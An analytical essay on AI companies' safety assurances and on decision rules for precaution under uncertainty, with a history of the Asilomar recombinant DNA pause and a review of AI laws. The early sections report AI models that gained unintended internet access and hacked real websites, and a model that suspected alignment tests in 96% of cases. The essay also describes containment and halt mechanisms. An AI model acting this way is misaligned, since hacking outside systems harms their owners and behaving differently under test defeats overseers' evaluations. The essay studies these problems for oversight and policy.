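The report's disclosures are a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice a problem. In 141,006 test runs, its AI had unintended internet access, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only after trouble at OpenAI led it to review its records.

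Another lapse was a safety failure. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers, which are filters meant to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. For eleven months the company was wrong about where its safeguard was working, though contractors may be less likely than strangers to want a weapon. It later revised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, as noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, but the new rating was still no higher than low.

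### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic also said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The number matters because the company's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what that version contained. Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

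Anthropic's public wording may have been literally true, but it made a borderline result sound clear. With a central estimate of 1.97 and METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the chance that the real factor is above 2 is close to even, or somewhat lower if Anthropic was right that its estimate was on the high side.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic's error was therefore about the pace of research.

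METR's own figure is uncertain. Its staff spent 11 weeks on the investigation and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR had stronger evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what the reviewers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers who rely on the higher figure have to trust METR, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

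Outside forecasters had also expected a smaller speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was tightening security in its research systems and slowing some of its work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal test of its hacking skills, and that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward).

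The August measures did not prevent a research model from gaining limited access to the internet in September, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's new safeguards, covering research, use by its own staff, and release to the public. A model must pass a review before moving to the next of these three stages. During research, the most advanced models now train without a live internet connection. If monitoring software detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Staff can also order a halt, which cuts off a research job's model output within 35 seconds.

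These assurances are better than a general statement that risk is low because people can test them, for example by ordering a halt and timing it. But the 35 seconds are counted from the order, so a fast halt offers no protection during the hours or months before anyone notices a problem. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually look for holes in the containment. They should find more holes than human testers would, provided they report what they find.

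The pause delayed OpenAI's most advanced training for eleven days, so safety work does not always help AI advance. It also shows that people can learn from small failures. OpenAI changed its systems after incidents far short of a catastrophe, and the same incidents led Anthropic to discover the 141,006 runs. Nobody can tell whether the pause prevented anything worse.

### Models that suspect a test

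OpenAI and Anthropic both test a model's alignment before their staff use it widely. These tests are good evidence only if the model behaves the same way when it thinks the situation is real. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

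Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model always passes the assessor's test, and a dangerous model that can't detect tests passes 10% of the time. If the model passes, the assessor's estimate should drop to about 1%. Now suppose that a dangerous model detects that it may be in a test 96% of the time, and always passes when it does. It will pass 96.4% of the time overall (0.96 + 0.04 × 0.1), so a pass should lower the assessor's estimate only to 9.7%.

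This is the worst case, because a model can wonder whether it is being tested without behaving any differently, and a safe model may wonder too. Assessors can also run many tests. In about four out of a hundred, the model would not suspect a test, and a dangerous model would have only a one in 10,000 chance of passing all four. But running more tests helps only if those four resemble real use and if a model that mentions no suspicion really has none.

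Anthropic argued in August that such awareness only partly undermines its tests. Mowshowitz objects that it undermines them most when the model is dangerous, which is the case that matters. The example above supports him, because a safe model would have passed with or without that awareness.

### Thirteen months of assurances

The record of these assurances is very short. Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025 and its first full risk report in February 2026.

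| Assurance | What people learned later |
|---|---|
| Filters block help with biological weapons (Anthropic, from May 2025) | The filters were off for 133 million contractor chats |
| Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is "very low but not negligible" (Anthropic, October 2025) | No known catastrophe |
| Catastrophic risk from automated research is very low (Anthropic, February 2026) | No known catastrophe, but METR found the argument inadequate |
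| AI has not yet doubled the pace of research (Anthropic, August 2026) | METR's estimate was about double |
| Tighter controls will contain research models (OpenAI, August 2026) | A research model gained limited internet access within five weeks |

Assurances about catastrophe have held so far, though this is weak evidence after so short a time. Assurances about particular safeguards and measurements have done much worse. Anthropic rates risks in words such as "very low", and unless it gives numbers for them, nobody will be able to check its calibration, however many reports it publishes.

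An assurance can also be correct but poorly supported. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objected that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, not that the conclusion was false.

It is hard to calculate a failure rate from the failures in the table. Nobody has a list of all the safeguards that worked as intended. The failures are also known largely because the companies looked for and disclosed them, so a more candid company can end up with a worse record than a secretive one.

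Outside reviewers could help, but so far they have depended on the companies' permission. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it redacted nothing, and the reviewers worked only from the company's own report. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot that puts assessors from METR and three other organisations inside the company, where they will be able to examine its safeguards and monitoring directly (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

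## Choosing precautions when the probabilities are unknown

A government that waits for forecasters to agree about AI has in practice decided to let development continue. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have proposed several rules for deciding without a probability that everyone trusts. The best known is the precautionary principle, the rule that the possibility of serious harm can justify protective action before there is proof.

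### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s, when officials were dealing with acid rain and a polluted North Sea. According to *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025), it now has more than twenty definitions, which differ greatly in strictness.

| Version | When it applies | Who has to prove what |
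|---|---|---|
| Weak (Rio Declaration, 1992) | Threats of serious or irreversible damage | Not stated, but measures must be cost-effective |
| Strong (Wingspread Statement, 1998) | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof |
| Super-strong (the environmentalist Brent Blackwelder, 2002) | A risk of significant damage that scientists are unsure about | Whoever proposes the activity must show that the damage will not occur |

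Governments adopted the weak version at Rio. They agreed that a "lack of full scientific certainty" was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures, but they left open which measures are worth their cost. The super-strong version would stop almost any new technology, because no scientist can show that a technology will never do serious damage. Kaivanto points out that this is a higher standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

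European companies have promoted a rival "innovation principle" since 2013. In its weak form, officials should fully assess how a proposed rule would affect innovation. An American think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, went further in 2019 and urged governments not to let speculative concerns hold back the concrete benefits of AI. This position is close to the reverse of the super-strong precautionary principle, because it puts the burden of proof on the regulator.

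Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of both principles are compatible, because each asks regulators to consider the consequences of two mistakes, blocking something harmless and allowing something harmful. If one mistake would be much worse than the other, the regulator should block or allow the innovation at once. Otherwise the regulator should wait and monitor, for example by allowing a trial of limited length and scale. Monitoring helps only if the evidence can distinguish harmful innovations from harmless ones. People who distrust the scientists disregard this evidence and act on what they already believed, and Kaivanto expects the public to polarise as a result.

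### Maximin and Rawls's three conditions

Maximin needs no probabilities at all, because it compares only the options' worst outcomes. The philosopher John Rawls made it famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but he thought it reasonable only in special circumstances, mainly when three conditions hold together:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The chooser cares very little about any gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
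- The other options have possible outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to state the precautionary principle more precisely. He imagined a choice between two options. Option A leads to either winning $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, B seems the sensible choice, since an extra $50 isn't worth the risk. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, so that people can't justify a precaution by inventing a disaster. He thought climate change and genetically modified crops both met the conditions.

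The condition about gains is the hard one to meet for AI. Forecasters have no reliable probability of extinction, and almost everyone would find it unacceptable. But a patient whose disease AI might cure has a great deal to gain, and anyone who believes the LEAP experts' forecast of ten extra years of American life expectancy can't dismiss AI's benefits like Gardiner's extra $50.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who led the White House's review of federal regulations under President Obama, made a similar objection in 2024. When a precaution requires almost no sacrifice, maximin gives the right answer, but so would any other sensible rule. People argue about precautions because they require large sacrifices. Removing the worst case for AI would also remove large gains in health, safety and income, and doing the same for pandemics might mean ordering everyone to stay home indefinitely. Sunstein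 also notes that Gardiner's example of genetically modified crops now looks badly out of date, since banning them could have deprived very poor people of cheap food.

He adds that a society faces many hazards at once. If it spent whatever was necessary to prevent one catastrophe of unknown probability, it might have nothing left for lesser disasters that have a 90% chance of happening.

Sunstein accepts maximin in some cases. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is under one policy than under another, and what people would give up to avoid it. Officials can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. If a new technology could bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst, maximin would require banning it, which seems foolish because a country can easily afford to lose $10 million. Sunstein thinks strong protection against a catastrophe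 is reasonable when waiting for more information would be imprudent.

Another cautious rule is to choose the policy least likely to cause a catastrophe, and to treat policies as equally acceptable when they are equally likely to cause one. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends earlier work by Martin Peterson to show that this rule conflicts with common sense. Suppose two policies each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe. If no catastrophe occurs, the first has a 90% chance of bringing prosperity and the second has a 90% chance of bringing a recession. Under the rule, the two are equally acceptable, although the first is obviously better. Using the other outcomes to break ties would fix this problem, but the rule would still rule out even the slightest increase in the chance of catastrophe, whatever the benefit, and hardly anyone makes decisions that way.

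### A worked example

Suppose a government can allow AI development, restrict it heavily, or impose conditional limits, such as safety tests that a model must pass before release. Suppose AI turns out to be either benign or disastrous. The payoffs in this table are invented and their units are arbitrary.

| Policy | Benign | Disaster | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | +100 | −1,000 | 800 |
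| Restrict | +20 | −200 | 80 |
| Conditional limits | +85 | −400 | 200 |

Maximin chooses restriction, because −200 is the least bad of the three worst outcomes.

Regret is the difference between a policy's payoff and the best payoff available in the same circumstances. If AI is benign, the best policy is to allow it, so restriction has a regret of 100 − 20, or 80, and conditional limits have a regret of 15. If AI is disastrous, the best policy is restriction, so allowing AI has a regret of 800 and conditional limits have a regret of 200. The minimax regret rule selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is again restriction, with a largest regret of 80.

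Expected value requires a probability of disaster, p. The three policies are worth:

- Allow: 100 − 1,100p
- Restrict: 20 − 220p
- Conditional limits: 85 − 485p

Conditional limits and allowing AI have the same expected value when 15 = 615p, which puts the probability of disaster at about 2.4%. Conditional limits and restriction break even when 65 = 265p, or at about 24.5%. Conditional limits therefore have the highest expected value between those two probabilities. In general, if a precaution lowers the value of the outcome by c when AI is benign and raises it by g when AI is disastrous, it breaks even when the probability of disaster is c/(c + g).

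Conditional limits are the best choice if the credible estimates run from 3% to 20%, whichever estimate is right. But if the estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, the best choice depends on which one is right.

Treating all outcomes as equally likely when nothing is known about them, as some people suggest, is a poor basis for a law because the answer depends on how people choose to describe the future. If the only outcomes are "disaster" and "benign", disaster has a 50% chance and restriction is the best policy. If someone divides "benign" into nine different good futures, disaster has a 10% chance and conditional limits are best.

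The breakeven probabilities also depend on the invented payoffs. If every disaster payoff were ten times as bad, conditional limits would be best for disaster probabilities from about 0.25% to 3.1%. That range includes both of the 2022 tournament's medians for extinction by 2100, 0.38% and 3%. If the benign payoffs were ten times as large, conditional limits would be best from 20% to about 76%. So people who agree about the probability of disaster can still disagree about policy because they value the outcomes differently.

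### When restriction moves the danger

In the table, restriction is assumed to make a disaster less severe. But it could make one more severe if developers responded by moving to a country with weaker safeguards. If this changed restriction's disaster payoff from −200 to −1,200, the maximin choice would be conditional limits, whose worst outcome is −400. Conditional limits would also be the minimax regret choice, because their largest regret would fall to 15. In both columns, restriction would be worse than allowing AI, so no probability of disaster could justify it.

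Maximin considers only the worst possible outcome, so it gives the same answer even if such a move is very unlikely. Opponents of almost any precaution can therefore use maximin to argue against it by describing a bad enough side effect, just as opponents of a technology can by describing a bad enough accident. Expected value takes likelihood into account, so a small chance of a move counts for less. If there is a 5% chance that development moves, restriction's average payoff in a disaster is −250, which is better than −400. The average falls to −400 only when the chance of a move reaches 20%.

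The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI and Harvard, describes a conflict of this kind in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). Limiting advanced AI to governments and a few trusted companies might stop terrorists from using it, but would also give a small group great power over everyone else. Spreading AI widely reduces that danger but makes misuse harder to prevent. Barak favours narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. Such restrictions would avoid some harmful side effects but offer little protection against a danger nobody can yet measure.

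### The burden of proof

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof falls on those who would restrict AI, because a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They add that if people used low estimates of AI risk to justify restrictions, those estimates would need the same scrutiny as high ones do now.

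Aryeh Englander, one of the essay's readers, replied that uncertainty doesn't favour leaving AI unrestricted, though he did not claim that it favours restricting AI. He was happy to support policies that help even if the risk is negligible, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but asked whether such policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

No policy in the table passes both tests. If the risk is zero, conditional limits do 15 worse than allowing AI, so they fail Narayanan and Kapoor's test. If disaster occurs, allowing AI is the worst choice, so it fails Englander's. Some real policies would pass both, such as better detection of new viruses, which would also help against natural pandemics. Governments can adopt these without settling the argument. But when a precaution means giving up some benefit, they have to decide how much to give up in case AI is dangerous. Assigning the burden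 of proof decides this without weighing the mistake of restricting safe AI against the mistake of allowing dangerous AI.

Regulators could also wait until harm occurs. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that regulators can't prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and recommends insurance and ways of compensating victims. This could work well for a faulty hiring program or a car crash but not for extinction, and few insurers or AI companies could pay for damage on the scale of a pandemic.

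### Precaution or cost-benefit analysis

The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that Narayanan and Kapoor's principle about controversial beliefs would invalidate a large share of existing law. Governments have acted on climate change and pandemics when experts could only estimate the danger. Tokson recommends maximin whenever a new technology poses more than a trivial risk of catastrophe, and he thinks AI is a prime example.

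He also denies that extinction estimates have no basis. A forecaster can separately estimate the chances that people build superhuman AI, that its goals conflict with theirs, and that it wipes them out, and multiply the three. Each step has some precedent. Machines already beat people at chess. An AI trained to sort data learned to delete it instead because that was quicker. Other species have been dying out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the Earth.

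These precedents show that each step is possible, but they barely narrow down how likely it is. Citing the same precedents, one person could give the steps chances of 50%, 50% and 40%, for a 10% risk of extinction, while another could give them 20%, 10% and 5%, for a 0.1% risk. Tokson also says that a majority of AI experts put the risk at 10% or more. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, so it was at most a slim majority.

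Tokson accepts that regulation would be unjustified if policymakers judged that AI's uncertain benefits outweighed its uncertain harms. This is sensible, but it is no longer maximin, which ignores the benefits.

*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), a paper for the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that US agencies use quantitative cost-benefit analysis for their rules even when the danger is extinction. On this view, officials cannot avoid probabilities because every decision implies one. For example, people who say that nobody can know the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway still take the train, which they wouldn't do if they thought an attack was likely.

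Sunstein accepts that people's choices, such as bets on draws from an urn, reveal a sort of probability, but he denies that these probabilities are always worth acting on. He cites the philosopher Jon Elster, who imagined asking a political scientist for the chance that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. The scientist could give a number, but nobody would base a decision on it.

Phillips-Robins is more persuasive on the practical failings of maximin. Suppose a heart drug would probably save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger to millions of people. A regulator following maximin would reject the drug. Maximin also can't rank pandemic policies, because the worst possible pandemic could happen under any of them. Gardiner would answer that regulators should ignore unrealistic threats. Phillips-Robins replies that deciding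 which threats are realistic requires an estimate of how likely they are, and officials who have made that estimate may as well use it to choose a policy.

Cost-benefit analysis can also produce strange results for catastrophes. The judge Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more. At that figure, a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of extinction is worth $600 million, but nobody can tell whether a reduction that small is real. A project that claims to reduce the risk of extinction could therefore rank above a programme that reliably saves thousands of people from air pollution.

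The result also depends on the shape of the probability curve at its extremes, where there is the least evidence. Climate scientists have estimated about a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by more than five degrees. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, warming above six degrees is very unlikely, but on a curve with a fatter tail, there is more than a 1% chance of warming above ten degrees, which would do far more damage.

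Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to start with the numbers but also to give a convincing argument in words, especially when a result depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss. Phillips-Robins also says that agencies neglect catastrophic risks and proposes that they report on them every year. Tokson and Phillips-Robins disagree about method, but both want the government to do more about catastrophes.

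### The recombinant DNA pause

Biologists had to choose precautions without knowing the probability of harm in the 1970s, when they learned to join genes from different species. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A student thought of growing the combined DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991) reports in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment.

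By 1973 other researchers had made gene splicing much easier. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes these as adding resistance genes to bacteria that did not already have them, and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria can exchange. Berg's group asked only for caution in experiments that put other animal DNA into plasmids.

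The letter had no legal force, but scientists universally observed the pause, according to the US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. One company that sold enzymes for cutting DNA enclosed a notice forbidding customers to use them for the experiments named in the letter.

In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow the pause in recombinant DNA research. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, describes an intense argument in which some scientists were reluctant to call any experiment hazardous in case the pause became permanent. Berg recalled that the debate changed when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and matching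 the precautions to it. The biologist Sydney Brenner proposed using bacteria bred so that they could not survive outside a laboratory. The conference agreed that most work could resume under these conditions, but that scientists should not yet do the most dangerous experiments.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of the research, turned this into detailed rules in mid-1976. The rules set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and compulsory showers, and three levels of biological containment. At the middle biological level, only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside. NIH could not regulate private laboratories, but it could withhold grants. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* adds that NIH had the scientific authority to set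 standards.

NIH's rules included a procedure for changing them. In 1977 and 1978, scientists reviewed the experiments done by then and concluded that the worst outcomes people feared, such as new super-germs, would not happen. NIH then moved many experiments into lower risk classes and allowed some that it had forbidden.

The pause was short. Asilomar took place seven months after the letter, although Peterson says experiments resumed with the 1976 rules, nearly two years after the letter. Berg's laboratory had already spent tens of thousands of dollars on safety improvements and needed more. The political burden was larger. Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, describes half a decade of hearings, lawsuits and proposed laws. Nobody has measured how much the pause delayed new medicines. Berg (2004) says in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that drugs and crops took longer than scientists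 had predicted because manipulating genes was harder than they expected, so the pause was probably not the main cause of the delay.

Berg also reports that scientists had by then done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. If each of 100 million experiments had the same independent chance of causing an accident, and none did, that chance would almost certainly be below one in 33 million. Only the later experiments, done under relaxed rules, could show what happens without strict containment. The fear of ordinary gene splicing was therefore a false alarm. This conclusion does not extend to experiments that make a dangerous virus more dangerous, which are a small and unusual part of the total.

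Berg organised the conference, so he is not a neutral judge of its success, but he doubts that others could easily copy it. The scientists raised the alarm themselves, before opponents had organised and before much money was at stake. The scientists also left out deliberate misuse. At about the time of the letter, the Soviet Union was secretly starting a programme to apply genetic engineering to weapons, and a voluntary pause among university biologists could not stop it. OpenAI's pause in 2026 likewise applied only to OpenAI.

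### AI laws as precautions

AI companies have adopted a version of the Asilomar idea that precautions should match the risk. They promise to add specific safeguards when tests show that a model has reached a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) calls these promises "if-then commitments" and points out that they don't require anyone to predict when the ability will arrive. If it never does, the safeguards impose little burden.

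Such rules depend on the quality of the tests. Suppose the chance of disaster in the table is 10%, so that conditional limits are best. In the earlier safety-testing example, a pass lowered a 10% estimate to about 1%, low enough for the government to allow the model. If the model could detect the test, a pass lowered the estimate only to 9.7%, and the government should keep its limits. Kaivanto's condition that evidence must distinguish harmful from harmless innovations is therefore a practical problem for AI regulators.

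People also disagree about where to set thresholds and whether a model has crossed them. Mengesha and colleagues note that companies' thresholds differ and that outsiders have no reliable way to check them. One example is the dispute over how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Sarma and colleagues warn against making responses automatic. AI has passed professional examinations and reached other milestones that once seemed remarkable, but none of them alone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues would use demonstrated abilities to guide security rules, but wait for measurable effects on jobs before changing employment policy, provided governments prepare for those effects in advance.

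Governments also need to be able to respond once a model crosses a threshold. Britain's national risk assessment leaves out new risks that are more than two years away or less likely than one in 100,000 a year. Even the tournament superforecasters' estimate for AI extinction, about one in 20,000 a year, is above that probability cutoff, but most of the risk lies beyond the two-year limit. Mengesha and colleagues propose preparing for a wide range of crises without ranking them by probability. In a pilot, they rated 13 government abilities under several decision rules, including one that considered only the worst cases. The ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries came near the top under most of the rules. If further studies confirmed this, governments could start preparing before they agreed on a rule. But the result is only suggestive, because the researchers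 did the ratings themselves, with at most two people rating each ability.

The European Union's AI Act relies less on measured abilities. Many of its rules depend on what people use a system for, and it classes uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing as high-risk. Companies were due to start meeting the main duties for these systems, including human oversight and risk management, on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed those duties to December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

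The EU's delay is easier to defend than one based on a lack of proof that AI does harm, which the Rio Declaration rules out as an excuse. A duty that companies don't know how to meet may not be cost-effective. But the delay harms people whom faulty hiring or credit software treats unfairly. The NIH rules had an advantage here, because officials could revise them as they learned more, while the EU had to pass new legislation to change its dates. The postponed duties mostly concern safety and individual rights rather than extinction, and the Act's separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

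Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in the U.S. Congress that puts a heavy burden of proof on the government. Under the version Politico published in October 2026, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a separate part that would override some state laws.

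A high standard of proof protects companies from officials who would block a useful model on a hunch, but it can also prevent worthwhile restrictions. If judges required a catastrophe to be more likely than not, the government could not block a model with a 30% chance of causing one, even though restriction has the highest expected value in the original table at any probability above 24.5%. The word "imminent" is also a problem, because a model may not become dangerous until months after its release, when someone finds a new use for it or steals a copy. Berg and his colleagues could not have met this standard in 1974, when they had almost no data on the risks of their experiments.
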